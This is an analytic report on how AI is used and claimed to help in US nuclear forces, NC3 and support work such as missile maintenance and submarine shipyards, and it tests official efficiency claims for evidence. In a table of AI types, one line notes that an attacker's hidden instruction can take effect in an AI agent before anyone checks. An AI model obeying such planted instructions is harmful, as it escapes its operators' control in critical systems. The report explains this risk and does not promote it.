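# AI in nuclear command, control and enterprise operations: claimed efficiencies and how to weigh them against risk

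## What is the nuclear enterprise, and where does AI enter it?

A nuclear enterprise consists of a state's nuclear weapons, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them, and the bases, laboratories, factories, people and communications that support them. Armed forces and weapons laboratories are now using artificial intelligence (AI) in parts of this work, from office paperwork to the defence of military networks. The United States publishes more about this than any other nuclear state. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that operating, sustaining and modernising US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2025).

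### Forces, laboratories and plants

The US can deliver its nuclear weapons in three ways, known together as the triad. Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles stand in silos across the Midwest, Ohio-class submarines carry Trident II missiles, and B-52 and B-2 bombers carry cruise missiles or gravity bombs. In a crisis, land-based missiles respond fast, but nobody can disable one after launch, whereas commanders can recall bombers. Submarines are the hardest to destroy because they stay hidden under water, which also makes them hard to reach with a message.

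Much of the equipment is old. General Stephen Davis heads Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and the land-based missiles. In *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Davis (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the Minuteman III had been on alert for 55 years. He counted 410 "age-out risks" that could affect the missile's availability, and described suppliers that have stopped making parts. Such a force has an obvious use for software that predicts failures or finds spares.

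The warheads belong to a separate organisation, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the Department of Energy. Its laboratories at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other components. Plants such as Pantex in Texas and Y-12 in Tennessee build, refurbish and dismantle the weapons. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and the laboratories have relied heavily on computer simulation since then.

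Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects all this to the president. Its systems detect an attack, inform the president and carry orders to the forces. By some estimates there are 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Nobody designed NC3 as a whole, and *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as a patchwork that separate military services built up over decades.

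The official term "NC3 Enterprise Operations" can be misleading. It appears in the mission list of US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear operations, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026). There it means running the NC3 systems themselves, but "enterprise operations" on its own more naturally means the supporting work: maintenance, supply, production, staffing and record-keeping.

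### One warning, from satellite to missile crew

The Pentagon assigns NC3 five functions, which Cortino and Murphy list as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management.

Situation monitoring includes detecting and tracking missiles. If a missile were launched from a silo in Russia, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland would then track it as it coasted through space. The warning system would combine the two sets of data, because US practice calls for two independent sources that rely on different physics. Sunlight reflecting off cloud, for example, might cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but not in a radar.

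Decision-making begins with a series of conferences over secure lines. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces them through an imagined Russian first strike. The first conferences assess the warning data. If the evidence of an attack strengthens, the president, the secretary of defense and senior commanders join a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate the response. An intercontinental missile may allow 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a submarine-launched one only minutes. Time spent on detection and conferencing reduces the time the president has to decide.

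Most of the planning happens long before the president has to decide. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans, and the president chooses among prepared options, which Strategic Command can adapt to the crisis. The president may also wait. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning of an attack, after the first detonations, or only once the attack was over.

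If the president orders a strike, force direction begins. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card. The command centre in the Pentagon then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Missile crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act before anything launches.

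Force management ensures that trained crews and working receivers are already in place. The Pentagon's definition covers the assignment, training and maintenance support of nuclear forces, so a maintenance tool in a missile field is officially part of NC3, however far removed it is from the president.

### Always and never

NC3 must meet two requirements, which Cortino and Murphy call "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, even with half the network destroyed, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. US officials use the term nuclear surety for the rules and tests that keep weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

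It would be easy to build a nuclear force that never fires by mistake, or one that always fires when ordered. Doing both is hard because many changes that help with one goal hurt the other. For example, if engineers lower the threshold at which a sensor reports a launch, it will miss fewer real missiles but raise more false alarms (warnings of attack when no attack is under way). A better sensor or algorithm can reduce both errors, but a single accuracy figure for a warning tool doesn't show which error improved.

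The requirement also makes efficiency harder to judge, because some delay in the nuclear enterprise is deliberate. Hays points out that designers built the electronic locks on US warheads partly to slow the process down, so that people have a last chance to check. Using a tool to cut ten minutes from the search for a spare part is clearly a gain, but using one to cut ten minutes from cross-checking a warning may not be.

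### Kinds of AI

"AI" covers several technologies, and they fail in different ways.

| Kind | Typical job | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern recognition in sensor data | Picks a missile's heat or radar track out of background clutter | It mislabels something unlike its training data, or a decoy fools it |
| Failure prediction | Estimates which part will break, and when | Rare failures leave few examples to learn from, so it misses them |
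| Optimisation | Searches for the best schedule, stock level or assignment of weapons to targets | It meets the stated goal and ignores whatever the planner forgot to specify |
| Language models | Draft, summarise and answer questions about documents | They produce fluent falsehoods, or drop the caveat that mattered |
| Agents | Carry out a chain of steps in other software, usually under a language model's direction | An early mistake, or an attacker's hidden instruction, takes effect before anyone checks |

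The first of these has a long history in nuclear warning. In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s US satellites were using automated recognition of infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background. Engineers wrote the rules for those systems and could inspect them. A modern neural network learns its rules from data, and its builders often cannot explain a particular output. Language models and agents are newer still, and can be used almost anywhere people handle text.

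### Applications by distance from a launch decision

The applications can be ranked by how many people and checks stand between a tool's output and an order to fire. Hays ranks NC3 applications in a similar way, rating predictive maintenance and training simulators as low risk, message routing and help with targeting as medium, and threat assessment by opaque models as high. Hays calls the ranking illustrative and attaches no probabilities to it.

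Most of the Pentagon's AI effort is outside nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" and that the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office business functions. This is two outside analysts' judgement of the whole department, not a count of programmes. It shows that AI is common around the nuclear force, but not which tools nuclear units have.

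**Office work** is the furthest from a launch, and people across the department use AI for it. Nuclear staffs do the same kinds of paperwork as everyone else, so they probably have some of the same tools. Not every improvement to their software involves AI, though. Davis praises an application that one of the command's airmen developed to replace many outdated trackers, and describes it only as software.

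In **maintenance and supply**, the clearest example in Davis's testimony is the B-1B, a bomber with a purely conventional role. The command is fielding a "digital twin", a computer model that mirrors the real aircraft, partly to predict maintenance needs. For the parts problem on the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile, Davis asks for steady funding and does not mention AI. Hays discusses predictive maintenance for antennas and hardened communications equipment as a possibility. This evidence suggests that the command that runs the nuclear bombers and missiles is adopting predictive tools, but that their use on the nuclear systems themselves is only under discussion. Maintenance units may well have tools that a commander's testimony would not mention.

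**Warhead modelling and production** are the work of the weapons laboratories and production plants. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. The laboratories also do a great deal of research unrelated to warheads, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much of the model's use would involve weapon design.

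**Cyber defence of networks** has the strongest public evidence of AI use inside NC3. In a passage about protecting NC3, Davis describes the command as using machine learning to "sense, monitor, and defend against" intrusions and denial-of-service attacks. Scharre and Depp also identify NC3 cybersecurity as an area of continued work. Davis writes that the command is "transforming", however, so some of these tools may not yet be in use. The risk depends largely on what the software is allowed to do by itself. A tool that flags odd traffic for an analyst is far removed from any launch decision, but one that reroutes messages automatically could unintentionally cut out a decision-maker, a case that Hays places at medium risk.

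**Planning** is harder to assess because the public record mixes conventional and nuclear work. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran, which were conventional. For nuclear forces, Davis describes a new Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System that combines older planning software into one real-time tool, but does not say that it contains AI. Strategic Command has said publicly that it wants AI to speed up human decisions and that it needs data scientists to do this. AI in nuclear planning therefore counts as sought.

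**Warning** systems are already semi-automated, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), which suggests AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that tells missile trajectories apart in cluttered conditions, as Hays reports, and the military is exploring AI to combine data from different sensors. These are trials and studies in related areas, and none of these public sources shows a modern machine-learning model in the chain used to tell a president that an attack has begun.

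**Advice in a crisis** comes closest to the decision. It would be decision support in the full sense, with software gathering information or proposing options for a person who then decides. Hays imagines tools that simulate how an adversary might react to a US move, or that suggest options the staff had overlooked. Such tools are only being discussed, and according to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Stated US policy keeps a human in the loop for nuclear use, meaning a person must act before a system's output takes effect.

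This ordering reflects how directly a tool could contribute to a launch, which differs somewhat from how much harm it could do. The same language model might summarise travel claims in one office and intelligence reports in a command centre during an alert. Hays rates automated sorting of information in command centres as medium risk because it changes what leaders see. Errors in support systems can also affect planning. If a maintenance system wrongly lists a missile as ready, planners may count on a weapon that won't fly, which undermines the "always" half of the requirement even with no AI near the president.

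Outsiders cannot measure how much stays secret, but secrecy is heaviest close to the launch decision, while officials can talk fairly freely about paperwork and spare parts. The directives that govern the certification of NC3 systems, the formal process for showing that they do exactly what they should, are classified. So is official information on alert levels, and unclassified details of modern warhead locks are unavailable. The public record is therefore best read as a minimum, and a less reliable one for warning and planning than for maintenance. Hays also notes that earlier editions of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters gave more detail than later ones about how emergency messages reach the crews.

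## What do officials say AI will do for nuclear forces?

General Anthony Cotton, who took over US Strategic Command in December 2022, and Admiral Richard Correll, who succeeded him in 2025, have made most of the public claims. Almost everything they promise is a gain in speed, such as planners producing options sooner or leaders hearing of a threat sooner, but they rarely say how much sooner or compared with what.

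### Cotton, 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 Cotton told reporters that AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. He added that the command had no plans for a WOPR, the computer that runs the US missile force in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

Cotton made a much broader case on 28 October, in Omaha, at a conference on the Pentagon's intelligence networks. In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024), he said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" so that leaders could respond to complex situations in time. He said advanced systems could inform them "faster and more efficiently" and that AI provided "decision advantage", which roughly means that a country's leaders understand a situation and act on it before an opponent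 can.

Cotton acknowledged that much of this was still far off. He said the command struggled to use its own data because the data came in different formats and new systems waited a long time for authority to operate, the security approval military systems need before use. Staff were still typing data in by hand. He also asked for research into how AI models might set off cascading failures or behave unexpectedly, and how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

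In *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons*, the technology news site 404 Media accused the US military of relying on "vague buzzwords and marketing hype". That fairly describes the October speech, in which Cotton named no particular tool.

Cotton was more specific three weeks later, when he spoke on 19 November at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, which published the transcript as *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). He complained that people thought he wanted AI to make nuclear decisions, but he said he wanted help with planning and routine work, such as tracking the status of his own forces and getting through surveillance products. He said terabytes of data would otherwise go to waste because his staff could not process them, and that AI could "really shave a lot of time off" these jobs. If the president asked for something,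 Cotton would like to come back with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of "a couple of hours".

Cotton's wish to cut a job from a couple of hours to two minutes is the closest that any claim about AI in these speeches and statements comes to a figure. He did not say that his staff had timed the job at two hours, or that any tool had done it in two minutes. The example probably concerns a slower crisis, in which the president wants something the existing plans don't cover and the staff have to check which forces are ready and work out how to use them. An incoming missile would not leave a couple of hours for that. Saving two hours in a slower crisis might matter a great deal, or hardly at all if the president had all day.

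In formal testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, Cotton said the command "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, 2025). The future tense and his reference to bridging "the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" suggest that adoption there had barely begun. He also expected AI to improve awareness of intrusions into NC3 networks and enable a "timely response".

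### Correll and Reed, 2025 and 2026

Correll took command with a slogan about using "data advantage for decision advantage, for warfighting advantage" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*, 2025). In his March 2026 posture statement, a commander's annual written report to Congress, he called AI "integral" to the mission and described it as a way to expand leaders' "decision space".

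That phrase can mean more time to decide or more options to choose from. The two can conflict, because a president who has twice as many options and the same fifteen minutes has less time to consider each one.

The most concrete account of AI already in use comes from a joint interview that Correll gave in June 2026 with General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world. They spoke at a Colorado facility of Sierra Nevada Corporation, the contractor for the Air Force's next airborne command post. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* quotes Reed as saying that AI let Transportation Command generate options for Correll "faster and sooner", so that Correll could speed up his own planning. One use was predicting how weather and sea states would slow a route or open a quicker one. Correll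 said AI was helping his staff to "accelerate decision loops" faster than US adversaries.

Reed mostly described transport, although the headline was about war plans. This matters for nuclear forces because Transportation Command may have to put people and equipment in place before Strategic Command can act. Reed's claim is stronger than most of Cotton's in one respect, because Reed described tools that people already use. But neither commander said how long it takes to produce a set of options now or how long it took before.

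In November, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reported that technical experts working beside Transportation Command's operators had built dozens of prototypes during the Iran war. That count doesn't show how many of the apps the operators kept, or whether those apps saved them time.

Correll gave two speeches in August 2026. At Strategic Command's Deterrence Symposium in Omaha, he listed AI among the many things the Pentagon was integrating while it rebuilt all three legs of the triad. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports Correll's argument that integration, not innovation alone, would determine military success. Salem does not report any claim about time or money saved.

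At an intelligence conference in Tampa, Correll said the nation that first fully and responsibly harnesses AI "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, giving intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders, and that wargaming software could model missions quickly. But he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet", and he wanted fewer demonstrations and more capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without". GovCIO Media's account of the speech includes no AI tool that has met that standard.

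Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports another part of Correll's Tampa remarks, in which he warned that potential adversaries could use AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". He therefore treats speed as a benefit for the United States but a danger when an opponent has it.

### The Air Force and the warhead plants

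The Air Force's witnesses said less about AI when they testified to Congress in April 2026. Davis mentioned using it for network defence but gave no figures. Two days later, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the service's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence, did not mention AI in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (Gebara, 2026). He covered missiles, bombers, weapon storage sites and an NC3 network of "over 150 systems", about three-quarters of them managed by his department.

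If AI were already saving Air Force nuclear units a lot of money, officials would probably say so in a budget request. The omission is weak evidence, since witnesses leave out a great deal, but it fits Cotton's account of a command that was still trying to get its data in order.

In his 2025 statement, Cotton likewise called for "efficiencies in development and production processes" in the laboratories and plants that work on warhead production, but did not connect them with AI.

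### Thirteen claims and four tests

An outsider can check a claimed benefit if the speaker gives a quantity, a baseline, the measurement period, and the method.

One claim about ordinary software is typical of official figures. Davis told senators that the airman's tracking application, the Nuclear Operations Centralized System, saves "over 10,000 man-hours annually", which equals the work of about five full-time people. The claim passes two of the four tests because it gives a quantity and a period. It fails the other two because Davis did not say how many hours the old trackers used to take or how anyone had calculated the saving.

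The table applies the same tests to thirteen claims about AI.

| Type of benefit | Speaker and occasion | Claim | What the speaker supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours or money saved | Cotton at CSIS, November 2024 | AI can "shave a lot of time off" tracking forces and handling surveillance products | None of the four |
| More equipment available | Cotton, Senate, March 2025 | AI improves awareness and response in NC3 network defence | None |
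| More equipment available | Davis, Senate, April 2026 | Machine learning helps defend against intrusions and denial-of-service attacks | None |
| Faster planning | Cotton at CSIS, November 2024 | Options for the president in "a couple of minutes", not "a couple of hours" | A rough quantity and baseline, both hypothetical |
| Faster planning | Reed in DefenseScoop, June 2026 | Logistics options "faster and sooner" | None |
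| Faster planning | Reed in DefenseScoop, June 2026 | AI predicts where weather will speed up or slow down movements | None |
| Faster planning | Correll in GovCIO Media, August 2026 | Wargaming tools quickly model missions | None |
| More time for leaders | Cotton, Omaha, October 2024 | AI informs leaders "faster and more efficiently" | None |
| More time for leaders | Cotton, Senate, March 2025 | AI will "enable and accelerate" human decisions | None |
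| More time for leaders | Correll in GovCIO Media, August 2026 | AI spots signs of change early, leaving more room for warning | None |
| Advantage over rivals | Cotton, Omaha, October 2024 | AI provides "decision advantage" | None |
| Advantage over rivals | Correll in DefenseScoop, June 2026 | Faster "decision loops" than adversaries | None |
| Advantage over rivals | Correll in GovCIO Media, August 2026 | A "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to harness AI | None |

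None of the thirteen claims passes all four tests, and twelve pass none of them. The exception is Cotton's "couple of minutes", but strictly speaking it fails too, because nobody had measured either number.

The two entries under equipment are there only because a denial-of-service attack puts a network out of use. None of these officials claimed that AI had made more nuclear missiles or bombers ready to fly. The closest example is the digital twin for the non-nuclear B-1B, but Davis doesn't call it AI or say how many more aircraft it will make available.

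Claims that AI would give leaders more time to decide could be tested by timing the steps that come before the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile warning leaves 20 minutes and that assessing it and bringing everyone into a conference takes 8. The president then has 12 minutes to decide. If AI cut the 8 minutes to 5, the president would have 15. A timed exercise could show whether the president gets those three minutes or the staff use them to look at more data. Timing alone would not show whether three more minutes lead to a better decision.

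Claims of advantage over rivals deserve the least weight. They rest on a comparison with Chinese or Russian staffs, whose speed US officials cannot measure. Commanders also have a reason to make such claims whether or not they are true, because publicly claiming an advantage in AI can help deter adversaries. Cotton told the Omaha audience that technological superiority "creates uncertainty in the calculus of our adversaries" and that adversaries must recognise American strength. He also had a recruiting motive, since he told the audience he was always recruiting.

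### Why the figures are missing

Secrecy accounts for some of the gap. If Strategic Command published how long its planners need to prepare a new option, an adversary would learn how much time it had before the United States could respond. A published detection rate for an intrusion-detection tool would help an attacker decide whether to attempt a break-in.

But the same officials publish other numbers that look just as sensitive. Cotton and Davis both told the Senate that the Minuteman III has a mission capable rate of 98 percent. Davis put the B-52's availability at 53 percent and described how maintainers strip parts from one bomber to get another flying, a practice that took 13,800 personnel hours in fiscal year 2025. These figures support requests for money, which may be why they are public.

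These figures would also make good baselines. If the Air Force gave B-52 maintainers an AI tool to forecast which parts they will need, it could report whether the 13,800 hours fell. That report would reveal little beyond what Davis has already told the Senate.

The early state of the work probably explains the lack of published figures better than secrecy does. In 2024 Cotton's staff could not get at much of their own data, and in August 2026 Correll still thought the country was behind where it should be. A trial with a handful of planners, on software that changes every few weeks, produces numbers that may not hold up, so an honest commander might prefer not to publish them. This defence works for tools still in development, but it is weaker for Reed's claim to DefenseScoop that AI was already making Transportation Command "much, much faster", because time savings can be measured once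 people use a tool every day.

Congress can get evidence that the public cannot. The armed services committees can take evidence in closed session, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has staff cleared to examine classified programmes. They could ask for timing records from exercises. Strategic Command held two command-level joint exercises in 2024 and its components held 25 more, according to Cotton. If half of the planning teams in a few such exercises used an AI tool and the other half worked without it, the results would supply all four of the missing items.

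Outside measurement is already normal elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise. Davis notes that the Air Force spent five months of 2025 operationally testing the helicopter that will guard the missile fields, and that its test centre wrote a report. Cotton said at CSIS that he had brought in federally funded research centres to "grade our homework a little bit" on NC3 modernisation. None of these officials described a similar evaluation of an AI tool.

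### Other nuclear states

There are far fewer recorded claims of benefits from outside the United States, and some of what Americans hear about Chinese and Russian ambitions comes from U.S. commanders. Cotton said in 2024 that adversaries were advancing in AI and that the United States was ahead. Correll warned in Tampa about what adversaries could do with the technology. These American assessments don't establish what Chinese or Russian officials themselves expect to gain.

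The best-known joint statements are about limits on the use of AI in nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi jointly reaffirmed human control over these decisions in November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. Readers can't tell from these pledges whether British or Chinese nuclear forces expect AI to save them time.

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. This is a claim of advantage over rivals, much like Correll's "profound, possibly existential advantage", but Putin was talking about AI in general and did not say what it would do for Russia's nuclear forces.

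## How much time or money has AI saved in maintenance, supply and weapons production?

On 24 July 2026 the Air Force asked companies for an AI agent to help manage the Minuteman III. The people who maintain the missile keep its data in about 60 disconnected systems, from shared networks to local hard drives, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment*. Working out when a part will need replacing takes them many hours. The Air Force wants a single interface that gathers design drawings, maintenance records and other data in near-real time. It acknowledged in its request that earlier attempts to centralise the data had failed.

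The Air Force wants the tool to cut manual compilation by a "measurable amount", which it will negotiate with whichever company wins a contract. It is still at the request-for-information stage, before any purchase, so there are no savings to measure yet. A negotiated figure would still be useful, because to agree on a sensible one, the two sides would need to know how many hours the work takes now.

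No public measurement appears to exist of the time or money saved by any AI tool used on a US nuclear missile or warhead. The available figures come from conventional bombers, transport aircraft and submarine yards, and in almost every case the organisation reporting the saving also runs the tool or is paying for it.

### What there is to gain on the Minuteman III

Nine days before the notice, a software company called Air (until recently Govini) announced a $31 million contract to map the suppliers for the Air Force's land-based missiles and find gaps. The work runs to June 2029 at Hill Air Force Base in Utah and covers both the Minuteman III and its replacement, Sentinel, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air Wins Department of War Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight Support*. Air has worked on the Minuteman III since 2022, which should be long enough to know whether its platform finds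 shortages that staff would have missed, but ExecutiveBiz's article gives no figure for this.

The platform's contract costs about $10 million a year. If an hour of staff time costs $100 (an assumed round number), the platform would have to save about 100,000 hours a year, the work of about 50 people, to pay for itself in labour alone. It probably won't save that much, but it could still be a good purchase if it warns the Air Force early enough to stock up on an essential part before the last maker closes.

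AI maintenance tools can't put many more missiles on alert. The Air Force must keep 400 ready to launch. If the 98 percent mission-capable rate that Davis reported applies to all 400, about eight are out of action on average, and even a perfect tool could return only those eight to service.

The gains therefore have to come mainly from labour, parts and service life, and service life may matter most. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* reports that delays to Sentinel have led the Air Force to study keeping the Minuteman III in service through 2050. Each of the 410 "age-out risks" that Davis counted could then cause problems for another two decades.

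### How predictive maintenance works

*Military Readiness* (Government Accountability Office, 2022) compares three ways of maintaining equipment, using a tyre as the example. Under reactive maintenance, a mechanic replaces the tyre after it bursts, by which time it may have damaged the suspension. Under preventive maintenance, the mechanic replaces it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past records to estimate when this tyre will fail, so that the mechanic can replace it shortly before.

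For an aircraft part, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Sensors record temperature, vibration, pressure or voltage, and maintainers record every fault and repair.
2. Engineers fit a model to the history of parts that failed and parts that did not. The model may use machine learning, though GAO notes that predictive maintenance doesn't always need it.
3. The software compares new readings with that history and flags a part that seems to be degrading.
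4. A maintainer decides whether to act on the flag.
5. If a spare and a trained person are available, the maintainer replaces the part at a convenient time.
6. Someone inspects the old part and records whether it really was failing, so that engineers can correct the model.

A tool can fail at any of these steps. Maintainers at one location that GAO visited said that having to document predictive maintenance separately took time away from more urgent repairs. If maintainers skip documentation, the last step, nobody learns which of the tool's flags were false.

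The tool also has to work better than what the unit already does, and a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a base has 1,000 pumps and 10 of them will fail this year. An unexpected failure takes 20 hours to fix and a planned replacement takes 5, so waiting for failures takes 200 hours. A tool catches 8 of the 10 failing pumps, which lets its vendor truthfully advertise that it prevents 80 percent of failures. If the tool also flags 40 healthy pumps, the base spends 240 hours replacing 48 pumps and another 40 hours fixing the two failures the tool missed. The total is 280 hours, 80 more than without the tool. If it flags only 10 healthy pumps, the total falls to 130 hours and the base saves 70.

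If the base loses 100 hours to each failure instead of 20, even the tool with 40 false flags saves 560 hours. Predictive maintenance therefore makes most sense for parts whose failure grounds an aircraft or takes a missile off alert, and it may not be worth the trouble for parts whose failure causes little disruption.

Predictive maintenance is harder to apply to missiles than to aircraft. A bomber produces new data on every flight, while a Minuteman III flies once, in a test, and Davis expects the hardware for test launches to become scarce. GAO found that all four services had made more progress with aircraft than with other equipment, partly because some aircraft already had the sensors. The Navy's 2022 instruction on predictive maintenance for ships and submarines allows exclusions for nuclear propulsion and ballistic missile systems. Success with a bomber's engines is therefore weak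 evidence that the same methods would work on a missile in a silo or a submarine's launch tubes.

### Bombers, transports and tankers

The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. In 2022, GAO reported that they did not regularly replace parts based on its forecasts. Officials had examples of success from limited experience, but they generally had no metrics for judging the results. Air Force officials had no specific measure and relied on general readiness statistics and professional judgement.

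They did give GAO two savings figures. On eight C-5 transport aircraft, they said, predictive maintenance had eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled work, only about ten per aircraft, and avoided $1.2 million in costs in less than two years. That is more than $14,000 per hour, far more than a mechanic costs, so most of the savings must come from something other than labour, perhaps parts or prevented damage. GAO does not break the figure down.

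The other figure was an estimated $5 million saved over two years on ten B-1 bombers, or $250,000 per aircraft per year. The Air Force began using predictive maintenance on a few components of the KC-135 tanker, which refuels the nuclear bombers, in 2019 and expanded the effort in 2021. It had started an assessment for the KC-135 but gave GAO no savings figure.

A few months later, *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reported a more impressive figure for the B-1. The Air Force had just made a tool called PANDA its official predictive maintenance software. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Lasher, of the office responsible for PANDA, said that in one case on the B-1 the tool had eliminated unscheduled breaks and cut the unscheduled maintenance hours "attributed to those systems" by 51 percent.

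The 51 percent saving applies to the systems the office selected, not to the whole aircraft. If those systems accounted for a tenth of the B-1's unscheduled hours, the saving for the whole aircraft would be about 5 percent. It is also unclear why about half of the unscheduled hours remained after the unscheduled breaks had stopped. The Air Force may count breaks and hours differently, but Lasher did not explain.

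The way the Air Force picks parts for these programmes probably inflates such results. Officials told GAO that they choose components partly by looking for "top degraders", the parts causing the most trouble. A part that has just had a terrible year will often do better the next year without any intervention, because some of the trouble was bad luck. In a before-and-after comparison, this improvement, known as regression to the mean, looks like an effect of the software.

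Such swings can be large. According to Davis, the rate at which maintainers cannibalise one B-52 to fix another peaked at 140 percent in January 2024 and averaged 70 percent in fiscal year 2025. Davis does not connect the fall with AI, but if the Air Force had introduced an AI tool at the peak, it could have credited the tool with halving the rate.

There is some evidence that predictive maintenance works. Army officials told GAO that sensors on an Apache helicopter had detected a problem with a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, possibly saving two lives. The Army also reported parts costs 12 to 23 percent lower on three types of helicopter over six years, and one company reported 30 to 50 percent fewer disruptions to airline operations. These sources also had an interest in the figures they reported, but there are many such reports, from organisations with different reasons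 for using the method. Good forecasts would probably save something on a bomber too, though how much is uncertain. They can't fix the B-52's main problem, which Davis attributes to parts that are unavailable or no longer made, because knowing in advance that a part will break helps little if there is no replacement to order.

By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations from 2022 as implemented. The Navy had chosen specific measures, such as maintenance hours per flight hour, and built a dashboard to report them. The Air Force had named a lead office and updated its plan, but the two recommendations that would produce evidence were still open: to set quantifiable metrics and goals, and to monitor and report results. It had expected to finish the metrics by December 2025 and the monitoring procedures by June 2026.

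The tools are less mature than the 2023 announcement suggested. *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (DefenseScoop, August 2026) reports that officials described most of the service's AI maintenance work as experimentation or market research. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who manages the bomber programmes, said AI-enabled maintenance would reach the B-52 within a year, but he called turning decades of old records into reliable predictions "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice". Engineers on the newer KC-46 tanker already use AI to check airworthiness documents for abnormalities. Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees the Air Force's mobility aircraft, was asking vendors where their data came from and how they would handle unreliable answers.

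### Submarine yards

The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) announced Ship OS, a system built on software from the data company Palantir. It reported that pilot projects had cut schedule planning at General Dynamics Electric Boat, which builds submarines, from 160 manual hours to under 10 minutes. It also reported that reviews of materials at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which overhauls submarines, had fallen from weeks to under an hour.

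The first claim is a 99.9 percent reduction. It is more specific than anything Strategic Command has published about AI, since it gives a task, a baseline and a result. The Navy did not say who timed the work, how many schedules they timed, or whether the 10 minutes includes preparing the data and checking the output. The phrase "manual hours" suggests that the 160 hours are human labour. If the 10 minutes is only how long the software runs, the two figures measure different things, and a planner may still spend a day or two on each schedule.

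According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*, the BlueForge Alliance paid for early trials at two private shipyards, Electric Boat and Newport News. The Navy said the trials saved hundreds of hours of labour on scheduling and material reviews. One schedule accounts for 160 hours, so if that total is complete, the trials covered very few schedules.

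Saving hundreds of hours is a tiny return on $448 million. At the same assumed $100 an hour, 160 hours of planning are worth $16,000, so the Navy would need 28,000 such schedules to recover its money. It instead expects the savings to come from shorter delays and higher output. This is sensible because a late submarine costs far more than the planners' time. But faster scheduling or review speeds up delivery only if work in the yard was waiting for it. If the yard is short of welders or a supplier is late, the submarine will be finished no sooner. The pilot figures don't show whether delays have shortened, but the Navy could test this by reporting each yard's days of delay before and after Ship OS.

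The people selling the system seem to accept that its value is still unproven. "We have to prove the value," said Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who leads Palantir's defence business (Breaking Defense, 2025). The initial contract lasts two years and aims to reach 100 suppliers, after which the companies are supposed to pay for the software themselves. Their decisions will be useful evidence of its value, because companies rarely keep paying for a tool that wastes their time, but the evidence will be weaker if their contracts let them pass the cost back to the Navy.

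In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress required a pilot programme to assess AI software in depots, shipyards and factories, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act*. A pilot that compared shipyards with and without the software could largely establish how much time or money it saves.

### Warhead laboratories and plants

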